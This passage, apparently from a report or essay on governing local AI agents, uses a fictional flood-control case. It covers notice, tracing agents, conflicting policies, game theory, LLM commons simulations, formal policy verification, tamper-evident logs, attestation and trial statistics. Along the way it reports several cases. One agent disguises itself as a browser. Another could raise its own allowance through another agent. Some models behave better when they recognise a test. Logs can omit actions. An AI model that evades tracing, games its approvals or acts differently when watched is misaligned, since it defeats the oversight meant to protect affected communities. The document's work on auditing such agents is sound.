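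Shi and DiFranzo chose the documents for their technical detail, and one person coded them, so the counts don't show how common such procedures are in practice. A company may have a complaints desk that its engineers never mention, though the desk does little to help outsiders who can't find it.

Shi and DiFranzo argue that the full log is the wrong thing to give an affected outsider. It may expose other people's data, and most of it will be irrelevant. The outsider needs to know which action affected them, under what authority, which organisation is responsible and how to get it corrected. For Downford, a useful notice might read:

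> At 23:10 Upford Council's relief agent started pump Mill-2 at 120 litres per second, under the flood mandate of 1 February. The reference is M2-0417. You can object by ringing the duty engineer, who can stop the pump.

The last five words matter most, because a form that reaches the council on Monday may help with compensation but won't keep homes from flooding. The council should also give Downford's residents standing, meaning the right to have a complaint heard, although they have no vote in Upford. Otherwise the engineer could dismiss their complaints on the grounds that the agent doesn't serve them.

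### Tracing an agent to its owner

Notice depends on the agent's owner being willing to be known. Otherwise the victim has to find the owner, and *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is hard. The victim can see what the agent did but not whose account ran it. The company hosting the language model has records of the account but doesn't know which of its many sessions did the harm. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was reconstructing a 2026 intrusion while OpenAI separately noticed odd behaviour in one of its own tests. No one established that OpenAI's agent was responsible until the two investigations were connected.

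Websites may not be able to rely on agents to identify themselves. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents give their names when they load a page, but xAI's agent presents itself as an ordinary browser and sends its requests from more than a thousand networks.

Chocron and colleagues propose that an authorised investigator plant a marker where the agent will read it, such as an invented reference code in a reply to its message. The investigator then asks the model companies to search their logs for the code within a short period. This works almost perfectly if the owner isn't trying to hide and the code reaches the model. Software that condenses a web page before the model reads it may remove the code.

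A sturdier marker combines features such as subject, layout and style, so that it survives rewording. When four of a page's five features had to match, the method found 96.9 percent of marked web pages but also matched 10.6 percent of unmarked ones. If 1,000 unrelated sessions were active at the time, about 106 would be false matches. Requiring all five features to match would reduce these to about 20, but the method would then find only 86.3 percent of marked pages. Someone would still have to check the matches before accusing anyone.

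The search works only for models that a company hosts and logs. Tang's preferred kami would run on a laptop in the community it serves and leave no such record. A town that wants local control should therefore provide another way to trace its agent, for example by listing it in a public register with a named officer and a phone number.

Even perfect tracing of messages would not be enough to establish what caused the flood, because water has no reference code linking it to its source. Downford would need Upford's pump records, readings from the river gauges above and below the town, and a flood model to separate the pumps' share of the water from the surge. Upford's council holds the pump records, so the mandate should require it to publish them as the pumps run, while Downford can still compare them with its own gauge.

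## When the mandates of two agents overlap

So far Upford has run the only agent on the river. Suppose Downford now sets up its own flood agent, and the regional water authority runs a third to watch the whole valley. The authority has also built a storage basin that both towns can pump floodwater into. Upford's agent could flood Downford's kitchens even if it were the only agent, but an overlap requires two agents whose mandates cover the same person, place, resource or decision. Each agent can then stay within its own mandate and still conflict with the other.

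| What overlaps | On the river | How it can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A member | A commuter lives in Downford and works at Upford's bakery | Upford's agent asks her to open the bakery as a food point on the night Downford's agent tells her to stay at home |
| A resource | Both towns pump into the basin | Each agent sends what its own town needs, and the basin overflows |
| A territory | Upford lies inside the region | Upford's rules permit what the region's rules forbid |
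| Permissions | Upford's agent reports water levels, and the regional agent grants extra basin space to towns that report high ones | Upford's agent can in effect grant itself more space |

### One person, several stewards

In January 2026 Botao Amber Hu, a researcher at Oxford, held a three-hour workshop in Chiang Mai, Thailand. Fifteen participants designed AI stewards for family life, knowledge archives and community resources, then tested them against invented crises. The paper *Kami of the Commons* describes a conflict that could arise when one person belongs to several commons, each with its own steward. A family's steward presses a man to come home for dinner, his software project's steward asks him to review some code, and the neighbourhood's steward calls him to a meeting. At present he would weigh these demands himself, but Hu worries that the stewards would bargain with each other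 over his evening. One group imagined a spouse hiring a "cheating agent" to get round the steward of the marriage.

Hu calls the work a provocation, and nobody at the workshop tested a working steward. The work is evidence about which conflicts people can foresee, but it provides little evidence about how often they would occur. Two of its recommendations apply to the river: negotiations between stewards should be open to audit, and no steward should make it impossible for anyone to leave its commons.

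Both agents can send the commuter their requests, tell her that the requests conflict, and let her choose, which is simpler than negotiating. The exception is an evacuation order, which should come from an official with the legal power to give one. The agents do need to compare her claims, since both towns might otherwise pay for the same flooded car. Sharing the registration number and the amount claimed would be enough.

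### Permissions that add up

Least privilege limits what one program may do. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) considers what an agent could bring about together with the other agents it can influence. Its method draws an arrow from agent *U* to agent *V* if *U* can write to something that *V* reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The resources they can act on must also be at least a minimum distance apart, which the security team chooses. Distance depends on the organisation chart, so two files in one department are close and two in different divisions are far apart. Sensitive resources can count for up to twice as much.

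If *A*(*V*) is the set of actions assigned to *V*, the "effective autonomy" of *U* is:

*E*(*U*) = the union of *A*(*V*) over *U* itself and every agent that a path of arrows from *U* leads to

Upford's agent may write water-level reports and pump within its allowance. The regional agent reads the reports and may raise the allowance, but has no pumps. If the analysis draws an arrow between the two agents, *E* for Upford's agent includes raising its own allowance, although neither the council nor the region gave any agent the power to take as much space as it likes.

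Parisel's test flags three patterns. In "decision manipulation", an agent that wants access can influence the agent that approves it, as Upford's agent can here. In "authorization composition", the agent that approves access can influence the agent that uses it. The third pattern is any chain of influence that connects two areas the policy wants to keep apart, such as medical claims and pump controls. In Parisel's worked example, set in a company, one agent supplies the evidence that another reads before approving a release to the first. Each scores about 0.22 against an individual limit of 0.5, so both would pass individual reviews, but the pair fails. A simple fix in Upford's case is to take the water level from a gauge that Upford's agent can't write to.

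The analysis identifies arrangements that deserve review but doesn't establish that anyone could exploit them. It ignores timing and conditional approvals and treats every message channel as two-way, so it will raise some false alarms. Its labels cover confidentiality and integrity but leave out physical safety, which matters most in a flood. It also assumes a single organisation chart showing everyone's permissions. Upford and Downford have no such chart, and neither council can see the other's policy unless they agree to share.

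### When the rules conflict

Suppose Upford's policy permits its agent to send up to 70 units of water to the basin in each storm, while the region's policy forbids any town to send more than 50. Nobody has granted extra space, and Upford's agent asks to send 70. Both policies apply, so the software at the basin needs a further rule for combining their answers. XACML, a standard language for writing access policies, offers several, including these three:

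| Combining rule | How it works | Answer to the request for 70 | Who gains power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deny-overrides | One refusal outweighs any number of permissions | Refused | Anyone who can write a prohibition |
| Permit-overrides | One permission outweighs any number of refusals | Allowed | Anyone who can write a permission |
| First-applicable | The first policy on the list that covers the request decides | Allowed if Upford's policy comes first, refused if the region's does | Whoever puts the list in order |

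Deny-overrides, which Upford's own checker already uses, is harmless within a single council's policy, but it gives each body a veto once several can add policies. Downford could forbid Upford to send anything, leaving half the basin empty. Refusing an action can also be unsafe, even though deny-overrides looks like the most cautious option. If the region forbids towns to stop their pumps while a hospital is draining, deny-overrides would keep Mill-2 running after its hose had burst.

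Under permit-overrides, the region's limit is only advisory, because Upford can permit itself anything. Under first-applicable, the first rule that applies wins, so a technician who sorts the configuration file may decide whether the region outranks the town without noticing.

A policy can also block actions it never mentions. Upford's policy ends with "refuse everything else". If the region's policy ends the same way and never mentions sandbags, deny-overrides would stop Upford from ordering any. A policy therefore needs a third possible answer, "not applicable", for matters outside its author's remit. XACML has another combining rule, only-one-applicable, which returns an error when more than one policy covers a request. The basin's software could pass that error to a duty officer and let each town send 50 in the meantime.

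For the river, it is probably best to divide the subjects, so that the region's policy prevails on the basin and Upford's prevails on its own streets. Software can apply this division, but a law or an agreement has to establish it. The region should also reconsider its flat limit of 50 units. The basin holds 100, so if the storm misses Downford and its agent sends only 10, the limit would keep Upford from sending 70 even though the basin has room. Each town could instead have a guaranteed 50 and the right to borrow whatever the other doesn't need.

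### When both agents are loyal

Now suppose no rule limits either town, and each agent cares only about its own town. Each must choose 50 or 70 before seeing the other's choice. The table gives the damage each town avoids, in millions.

| | Downford sends 50 | Downford sends 70 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Upford sends 50** | 0.8 each | Upford 0.3, Downford 1.0 |
| **Upford sends 70** | Upford 1.0, Downford 0.3 | 0.4 each |

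If Downford sends 50, Upford saves 1.0 million by sending 70 and only 0.8 million by sending 50. If Downford sends 70, Upford saves 0.4 million by sending 70 and only 0.3 million by sending 50. Downford's agent faces the same figures. Two perfectly loyal agents will therefore both send 70, and each community will save 0.4 million instead of the 0.8 million it would have saved if both had sent 50. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A more loyal agent would make the same choice, and so would a cleverer one if it considered only this storm.

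Enough concern for the neighbour would change the result. Suppose each agent gives the other town's savings a weight of *w*. Against a neighbour that sends 50, sending 50 is then worth 0.8 + 0.8*w* and sending 70 is worth 1.0 + 0.3*w*, so sending 50 is better when *w* is above 0.4. If a council set *w* at 0.2, its agent would still take advantage of a restrained neighbour by sending 70.

Repetition can also help. Let δ be how much the next storm counts compared with this one, allowing for the chance that it never comes. Suppose each agent sends 50 until the other sends 70, and sends 70 in every storm after that. An agent that breaks the pattern gains 0.2 now and loses 0.4 in each later storm, so it does at least as well by holding back if:

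0.2 ≤ 0.4(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 0.4δ / (1 − δ)

This holds when δ is at least 1/3, so restraint can last if the next round counts for at least a third as much as the present one. It isn't guaranteed, because two agents that always send 70 have no reason to change either. Each agent must also be able to see what the other sent. Permanent punishment is a harsh response to what may have been a faulty meter, but a shorter punishment deters less. If the agents return to 50 after one round of punishment, the agent that breached loses only 0.4δ from it, so δ has to be at least 1/2.

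The six-week term weakens this arrangement. In the last storm, an agent has no future cooperation to lose, so it sends 70. If both agents know which storm is the last, they also have no reason to keep the agreement in the storm before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier storm. Nobody knows in advance which storm will be the last, but late in week six the chance of another one before the mandates end may well fall below a third. The councils can fix this by making the agreement themselves, so that a breach by this spring's agent counts against next year's agent.

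### What language models do with a shared resource

Researchers have run games of this kind with language models since 2024. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a lake, a pasture or a river. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and whatever the agents leave doubles each month up to that limit, so they can together take 50 tons from a full lake without reducing the next month's stock. They choose their catches privately, then see everyone's figures and talk. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses.

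GPT-4o, the best of fifteen models, kept a shared resource going for twelve months in 53 percent of runs, and most models never managed it. Letting the agents talk to each other reduced overuse by 21 percent. Survival also improved when the prompt told agents what would happen if everyone took more than the safe amount. When a newcomer with orders to maximise its own profit joined four established GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell from 53 to 33 percent.

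Those models are very old, but newer ones have similar trouble when supplies are short. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of a model a shared electricity reserve that renews itself. The prompt told each agent to keep its own supply running and warned that heavy use could reduce what was left for everyone later. The agents couldn't communicate. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved the reserve when it could renew itself fast enough to meet demand. When demand was 20 percent above that level, they nearly emptied it in 29 of 30 runs, and most of the shortages came in the second half.

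Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even purely self-interested users would have preserved the reserve instead of draining it if they gave each next round about 94 percent of the weight of the present one. The agents behaved like users who gave it 90 to 92 percent. In the basin, a third was enough, so the threshold depends heavily on the resource, and the towns would need to calculate their own. More reasoning helped Gemini a great deal but made no significant difference to the other two models.

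The number of agents also matters. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three small models to write strategies for a selfish user or a public-spirited one, and turned these into programs that played against each other anonymously. Simulated users then copied whoever was doing better. On a scale from 0 for the worst possible total to 100 for the best, groups of four ended at 91 in the shared-resource game, while groups of 64 ended at 15. With 64 players, Gemini's strategies scored only about 50 even when all of them were public-spirited. These results suggest that agents for two towns could share a river well, but that thousands of local agents may struggle to share one country's power grid.

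Agents can also make their own rules. In Rehm (2026), *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, five agents sharing a GovSim lake could propose laws as short programs, vote on them and live under them. A law might cap catches, move savings or expel a member. When fish were plentiful, the fishery lasted and nobody starved in 75 percent of runs with lawmaking, compared with 52.5 percent without it. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Rehm then let the lake shrink until it could feed only four of the five agents.

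| Arrangement when the lake can't feed everyone | Runs in which the fishery lasted and nobody starved |
| --- | --- |
| No laws | 0% |
| Laws by majority vote | 2.5% |
| One agent can enact laws alone | 15% |
| Majority vote, with more reasoning | 27.5% |
| Majority vote, with a stocked treasury | 27.5% |

The last two rows leave out a large difference in how the agents succeeded. The agents that reasoned more succeeded only by expelling someone, whereas all five agents stayed in ten of the eleven successful runs with a treasury. The agents with a treasury still had to pass a law to share it out. This gives Upford and Downford a reason to set up a joint compensation fund before the storm, when neither knows who will need it.

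Rehm also found that the way a law was presented affected the votes. The same expulsion law passed 8 percent of the time when the ballot's preview named the victim, and 55 percent when the expulsion would only take effect later. Councils should therefore be slow to let their agents ratify agreements. None of these experiments used today's strongest models or made the agents accountable to a town or subject to a court, so the failure rates don't apply to the basin. The failures' dependence on scarcity probably does apply, and a flood agent works mostly when space is scarce.

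### Treaties and escalation

The towns' options depend on how much authority they share. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance common to any two agents that interact. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. If Upford uses one agent to read claims and another to order repairs, it can fix a conflict between them by changing either one. Under federated governance, several organisations accept a common framework, which a basin treaty would create. In open environments, the agents have no common authority. Upford's agent enters such an environment whenever a claimant's own AI assistant writes to it, and Reid and colleagues advise treating such assistants as possibly hostile.

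Reputation is one substitute for a common authority. *CoopEval* (2026) includes a version in which agents meet new partners each round and can see how those partners behaved before. Upford and Downford need this less, because neither can switch to a different neighbour.

Reid and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint fails, because an organisation that limits its own agents loses out to those that don't. The same would apply to towns that promised to hold back without a treaty. Reid and colleagues would put the limits into the shared framework, through quotas, prices or rationing, with automatic brakes when total use gets too high. They also want to hide the trigger points so that agents can't operate just below them, which is hard to reconcile with a council's duty to publish the rules it enforces. At the basin, a valve that closes once a town has sent its share would enforce the limit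 without secrecy.

A treaty first has to define its terms. Reid and colleagues give the example of an order for "18" of coffee on "03-07-2026", which the buyer's agent reads as 18 bags on 7 March and the supplier's as 18 crates on 3 July. Similarly, "fifty units" could mean fifty per storm or fifty per day. The treaty also needs a meter that both towns can read, someone to hear disputes, and a penalty. A town gains at most 0.2 million by exceeding the limit, so a penalty above that removes the temptation if it is certain to be imposed. If the meter detects only half of breaches, the penalty has to exceed 0.4 million.

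The councils would have to sign the treaty, because neither agent has authority to bind its town. They could also exchange the programs that decide how much to pump. Willis and colleagues had their models write strategies as fixed code partly so that people could read and reject them before use.

Some disputes will still be too big for the towns. Under the principle of subsidiarity, the most local body able to handle a problem should do so. Problems it can't handle are escalated to a higher body, as the River-Steward did with its housing problem. The weak point is the decision to escalate, because an agent about to save its town 1.0 million at a neighbour's expense has little reason to report that the matter has become regional. The trigger should therefore be a fact that the agent doesn't control, such as the basin passing 90 units or two policies producing opposite results. The treaty should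 also set an interim rule for the period before a reply arrives, since a dispute at three in the morning may have to be handled under that rule alone.

Ostrom's principles for lasting commons suggest how to arrange the levels. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) lists among them quick and cheap ways to resolve conflicts, respect from outside authorities for users' right to govern themselves, and nested layers of organisation when a resource belongs to a larger system. On the river, each council would decide which of its own streets to drain first. A joint board from both towns would share out the basin, and the region would deal with effects further downstream. Unlike the top of a chain of command, the region would have no say over whose cellar is drained first.

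The evidence for nesting comes from human communities. *Kami of the Commons* points out that Ostrom's overlapping institutions relied on people using their judgement to navigate them. Agents that pump all night and settle matters in seconds leave much less time for human judgement. The board would need to agree its quotas before the storm and keep the power to stop both towns' pumps during it.

### Does an arbiter bring back the centre?

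The region could avoid much of this by appointing a common arbiter whose decisions bind both agents. But the main reason for having local agents was to avoid concentrating power, and an arbiter that can overrule every town seems to concentrate it again. Anyone who captured the arbiter could flood whichever town they liked. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) studies an extreme version of this danger, a simulated society in which one agent has a formal right to take everything left in the shared pool. A powerful centre also doesn't reliably solve the problem it was created to solve. Rehm's single lawmaker showed no statistically significant improvement over a majority vote, and had fewer successes than the voters with a treasury.

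This is a good objection to a general arbiter, but if no arbiter can settle a dispute over the basin, the power to decide it passes to the town with the bigger pumps. Downford, at the bottom of the river, would probably prefer a regional official it can complain to.

The practical question is therefore how much power the arbiter needs, and for the basin it needs very little. It has to read a meter, close a valve and collect a penalty of a little over 0.2 million. It doesn't need access to claims files, or contractors and pumps of its own, and once the shares are fixed it doesn't have to weigh one town's welfare against the other's. The arbiter needn't be an AI agent, since three people with telephones, a valve and a published rule could do the job. Tang similarly allows larger systems to bring smaller ones together temporarily, but not to set permanent policy for them.

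Even a small arbiter needs a check. One possibility is to let its subjects leave. In *The Delegation Dilemma* (2026), thirty language-model agents can set up, join and abandon governing centres, so an agent exploited under one can move to another. Hu also wants people to have a right of exit. Upford could leave a treaty in the same way, but the river would still carry its water to Downford, so the towns would need other checks. Both could appoint the arbiter's members, and either could appeal to a court.

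*Kami of the Commons* warns of an infinite regress, in which every steward needs another steward to govern it. On the river, the courts and the voters can end the regress, much as electoral law settled the argument over who may vote in Upford.

A fixed term for the arbiter would be another sensible check, but it would let either town end the arrangement by refusing to renew the term. Upford might do so if it thought it could send 70 for a storm or two before Downford responded. The treaty could remove that incentive by keeping the last agreed shares, and the valve that enforces them, in place until the towns appoint a new arbiter.

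## Checking that the bounds hold

Upford's council can tell Downford that its relief agent stays within its mandate, but Downford has good reason to ask how the council knows. Some parts of that claim can be proved mathematically, but others can only be tested.

| Claim | Best available evidence | What could still be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The policy permits no pump outside Upford | A proof | The records may give the wrong town for a pump |
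| The approved agent ran last night, and the log lists everything it did | Attestation, plus records that somebody else keeps | The agent may have acted by a route that nobody records |
| The agent rarely oversteps | Repeated trials | The flood may differ from the trials |
| The agent gives Downford's losses a fifth of the weight of Upford's | Paired trials that change only who is a member | The weight may be different in other decisions |

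### Every request a policy permits

An engineer could test Upford's policy on a hundred sample requests. A solver can check it for every possible request, provided the policy is written in a suitable language, such as Cedar, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) released as open source. Cedar's rules combine in the same way as those in Upford's policy. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Cedar* how they kept the language simple, with no general loops, so that a solver can analyse it exactly.

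In Cedar, the rule for starting pumps might look like this:

```
permit (
    principal == Agent::"relief",
    action == Action::"start_pump",
    resource in Area::"Mill Street"
) when {
    context.flow <= 150
};
```

The council wants to know whether this rule could ever let the agent start a pump outside the town. Cedar's analysis software translates the rule into a logical formula and adds the unwanted condition. For a request *q*, the result is roughly:

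permitted(*q*) ∧ town(pump(*q*)) ≠ "Upford"

A solver then looks for values that make the whole formula true. Here it finds a pump that belongs to the Mill Street area but whose record gives its town as Downford. Such a pump need not exist today, because the solver considers every set of records that the database's format allows, including those that would result if the water authority connected a Downford pump to Mill Street's drains next week. If the council adds `resource.town == "Upford"` to the rule, the formula requires the town both to be Upford and not to be Upford. No values can satisfy that, so the rule never permits a request concerning a resource outside Upford.

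*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) presents five analyses of this kind, one of which checks whether two policies ever permit the same request. Upford could write a second policy that permits only pumps outside the town and check that it never overlaps with the first. Torlak also proved the method correct in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each proof. So if the software reports that no such request exists, none does, and if it reports an example, the policy would permit it. On eight example applications, the software solved typical questions in less than 40 milliseconds and found likely mistakes in three of the applications.

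People easily miss mistakes in access rules. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives the example of a photo-sharing application whose developer splits one long rule into three shorter ones. The new version seems equivalent, but it stops people from viewing their own private photos.

Torlak's proof assumes that the solver is correct. Every day, AWS also runs random inputs through a separate version of the software, written in another language, Rust, and compares its answers with those of the proved version. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) reports that the developers found four bugs while proving that Cedar's policy validator, which checks new policies for errors, works properly.

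For Upford, a wrong record is a more likely problem than a faulty solver. If somebody enters the wrong town for a pump, the proof still holds even though the agent runs the wrong pump. The proof also covers the agent's requests, but Downford is concerned with what happens to the water. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* sets out three conditions for extending a mechanical check from requests to effects: the policy and the descriptions of each tool's effects must use a simple enough logic, the descriptions must leave nothing out, and the agent must be unable to bypass the checker. Upford could probably meet these conditions for checking which pumps run, but is unlikely to meet them for checking where a contractor puts the soil.

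### When agents can pass on permissions

A Cedar proof covers one fixed policy. Checking is harder when the permissions can change, for example because agents can create other agents and share permissions with them. The council might then ask whether any series of permitted changes could let the relief agent open the sluice gate.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied this question using a table. Each row is a person or program, each column is something they might act on, and each cell lists the rights that the row has over the column. Commands change the table, as in this example:

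```
command lend(owner, friend, thing)
    if own in (owner, thing)
    then enter operate into (friend, thing)
```

If the engineer owns the gate, the engineer can use this command to let the relief agent operate it. A right "leaks" when a command adds it to a cell that lacked it. Many leaks are harmless because owners may lend what they own. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing trusted people from the table before looking for leaks. They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such system and every starting table, whether a given right can leak.

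The proof uses permissions to simulate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each square of the tape becomes a program in the table, the symbol on it becomes a right that the program has over itself, and each move of the machine becomes a command. Commands can create new programs, so the tape can grow without limit. One particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can predict for every Turing machine whether that will happen, so no algorithm can predict every leak.

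The theorem doesn't apply to restricted systems that can't imitate an arbitrary computer. If no command can create anything, the table has a fixed size and a finite number of possible contents, so software could in principle check them all, though this might take impossibly long. If each command can make only one change, any possible leak can happen through a fairly short sequence of commands, so software can search the short sequences to find out whether a leak is possible. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found that the original argument about one-change commands wrongly ignored deletions, and they repaired it. They also showed that the main theorem holds under more natural definitions of safety. According to *The Design and Demonstration of an Actor-Based, Application-Aware Access Control Evaluation Framework* (2013), Lipton and Snyder described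 a more restricted system soon after the original theorem, in which the time needed to check for leaks grows only in proportion to the size of the problem.

Modern systems can still be hard to check. Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model*, studied a restricted form of an American standard for access control. An algorithm can always answer the safety question for this form, but it probably takes exponential time in the worst case. With 40 possible connections between users, roles and resources, a naive search has more than a trillion combinations to consider, while their method has fewer than three million. Their method comes close to its worst case when a system has many rules that make fraud harder by stopping people from holding two roles at once, such as preparing and authorising the same payments.

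Upford can avoid most of this difficulty by fixing its list of agents for the six weeks and letting them delegate only with macaroons, whose permissions no holder can widen. Harrison and colleagues point out that their theorem does not rule out proving particular systems safe.

### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

A sound policy is of little use if the software doesn't apply it, so Downford will also want to know what the agent did. A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable. It relies on hashes, which are short codes that software computes from data. Nobody can feasibly find different data with the same hash. In the log that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, the hash of each entry depends on the hash before it:

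*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *i*, entryᵢ)

Suppose a clerk changes the flow in entry 417 from 180 to 120 litres per second. The hash of that entry no longer matches, and correcting it means the hash of entry 418 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. A clerk with control of the whole log could still recompute every later hash. The council could detect this by sending the latest hash to Downford every hour, because a rewritten log would not match the hashes in Downford's files.

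The same design helps with privacy. *aiAuthZ* computes its hashes from a digest of the sensitive details, not the details themselves, so the council could erase the mention of dialysis after 90 days without breaking the chain. If software combines the hashes in a tree, a short proof can show outsiders that the log contains a particular entry without showing them the rest. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design by Crosby and Wallach in which a three-kilobyte proof is enough for a log of 80 million events. A Downford resident with a notice about action M2-0417 could confirm that the action is in the log without reading anybody's claim.

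None of this makes the log complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that protects the events it records but doesn't guarantee that every event reaches it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) reports a test with 28 deliberate omissions and false entries. A hash-chained log kept by the agent's own software revealed none of them, while a log kept outside that software revealed all 28. If Upford's software never records a fifth pump, every hash will still match. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that outsiders must still trust the operator if the log is kept within the operator's systems.

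A single authentic log entry can prove that the agent exceeded its mandate, as long as the list of what the council had authorised is complete. A clean log from the council isn't enough to prove that the agent never did, because that would at least require every action to pass through a point that the agent can't bypass and where somebody else records it.

Each entry should also be traceable to a person. Surapani and colleagues cite an industry survey in which only 28 percent of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their systems. They recommend recording the original task, the chain of delegation, the inputs and outputs of each tool, and the rule that allowed or blocked the call. Even a signed entry proves only that somebody with the right key approved the task, not that the duty engineer meant to approve what the agent did four steps later.

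### Attestation and outside meters

Downford may want to check that the agent in use is the one the two towns tested. Remote attestation provides evidence of this without letting anyone inspect the machine. A protected area of the processor takes a hash of the software as it loads and signs a report with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. Downford checks the signature and compares the hash with the approved version's. The hardware is fairly ordinary. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes that phones already use such protected areas for biometric login. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a valid report is evidence that the approved software started on genuine hardware. The strength of that evidence depends on the hardware, how current the list of approved versions is, and trust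 in the manufacturer.

Because an agent is more than its model, *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a check that covers the model, its tools and a hash of its instructions, and prevents the agent from running if anything differs from the approved version. So far the check has only been simulated, without signed reports. Even a perfect check would not cover the claims and old council minutes the agent reads as it works, and an approved agent can still make mistakes. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting whether an agent's observed actions satisfy constraints derived from its job, which is closer to what Downford cares about. That again depends on observing all the actions. An attestation also covers only one machine, so the council would have to show that the pumps accept commands from no other machine.

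For some limits, the simplest evidence is a meter that the council doesn't control. Suppose the log shows two pumps each moving 120 litres per second for eight hours and lifting the water five metres. That is about 6,900 cubic metres, which takes about 160 kilowatt-hours if the pumps are 60 percent efficient. If the electricity company's meter shows 300 kilowatt-hours, some pumping is probably missing from the log, even if its hashes match. The council's bank can likewise cap the agent's spending and report the total.

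### What a single log cannot settle

Even a complete log can't confirm noninterference, because that property compares pairs of runs and a log records only one. If Hale Drainage received an order for Monday, the log can't show whether a healthy claimant at the same address would have received the same treatment. The council's other claims are unlikely to help, since no two households differ only in the claimant's health.

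An auditor can create the missing comparison by replaying the claim with "home dialysis" changed to "none". A language model's output varies between runs, so each version needs many replays. If the order goes out for Monday 60 percent of the time in one version and 55 percent in the other, the auditor needs about 1,500 replays of each for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. These replays would test only one claim and one change. Garby and colleagues' proof covers every pair of inputs, but only for programs written in their own language.

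### Three hundred clean trials

No proof can yet show that a language model will respect a limit that the software doesn't enforce, so the council has to rely on trials. Suppose its agent goes through 300 independent trials without a breach. If the true rate of breaches is *p*, the probability of that result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95 percent upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

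If the true rate were above 1 percent, a clean result would occur less than 5 percent of the time. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean trials.

| Independent trials without a breach | 95% upper bound on the rate | Breaches in 10,000 actions at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The last column treats each trial as one action. A single breach in 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6 percent. The council would need nearly 600,000 clean trials to be similarly confident that 10,000 actions would have at least a 95 percent chance of containing no breach.

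Repeating a trial takes much less work than inventing a new one, so people are tempted to run 10 scenarios 30 times each. That gives 300 runs but only 10 scenarios. If the council counts each scenario as one trial, the upper bound rises to 26 percent.

The bound also assumes that the flood will resemble the trials. After five weeks the agent will have read hundreds of claims, whereas a trial may last a few minutes. The supplier may have updated the model, although attestation could reveal that. A fraudster will keep trying until a claim works, rather than submit claims at random, so a trick that succeeds 1 percent of the time will probably succeed within a few hundred attempts. Some models may also behave better when they recognise a test, as Kanchi suspected of Claude Opus 5.5. Trials can also overstate the risk, since those in AuthorizationBench contain more temptation than most working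 days.

A realistic trial can still miss faults in coordination. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that the timeouts and simultaneous requests that expose these faults may never occur in a normal run, and recommends causing them deliberately. Upford's testers could cut the connection to Hale Drainage halfway through an order, or withdraw the engineer's approval while the agent is acting on it.

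### Moving the town boundary

The council's promise about the agent's concern is harder to check. Suppose the council has told Downford that its losses get a weight of 0.2. An auditor can test this with pairs of cases that differ only in whether the affected person is a member. It is better to create these pairs by moving the town boundary than by changing the person's address, which would also change the street, the slope and perhaps the value of the house. In one version, the last house on Mill Street is just inside Upford, and in the other it is just outside.

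The agent can drain the street by a short route, which does 10,000 of damage to that house, or by a longer one, which spares the house but costs other Upford residents *c*. Both routes use Upford's own pumps, so the agent has the same authority in each version. The auditor varies *c* to find the highest value the agent will accept to spare the house. If the agent applies a simple weight to outsiders' losses, that weight is the highest value for an outsider's house divided by the highest value for a member's. Another case tests whether the agent will help an outsider, rather than whether it will avoid harming one. In this case, a natural surge will do 10,000 of damage to the outsider's house unless the agent pays *c* to send a warning.

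| Form of concern | Most it pays to spare a member | Most it pays to spare an outsider | Most it pays to warn an outsider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members only | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Members, plus a weight of 0.2 on outsiders | 10,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Members only, with a limit of 5,000 on harm to outsiders | 10,000 | Any amount | 0 |
| Everyone equally, with local duties | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

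The auditor should also vary the damage. If the short route did only 4,000 of damage, an agent with a limit of 5,000 would pay nothing to spare the outsider, while an agent with a weight of 0.2 would pay up to 800. If the amount the agent will pay changes gradually as the damage varies, that suggests a weight, while a sudden change suggests a limit.

The auditor can easily change two things at once by accident, as happened in about half of Pochampally's pairs on stakes and reversibility. The agent may doubt an outsider's account of the damage, which would look the same as giving outsiders' interests a low weight, so the same inspector should supply the figure in both versions. The towns' names may carry associations, so the auditor should swap them in half of the pairs. Any old council minutes should appear in both versions or neither, because Chen found that a history of favouritism changed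 how models divided points.

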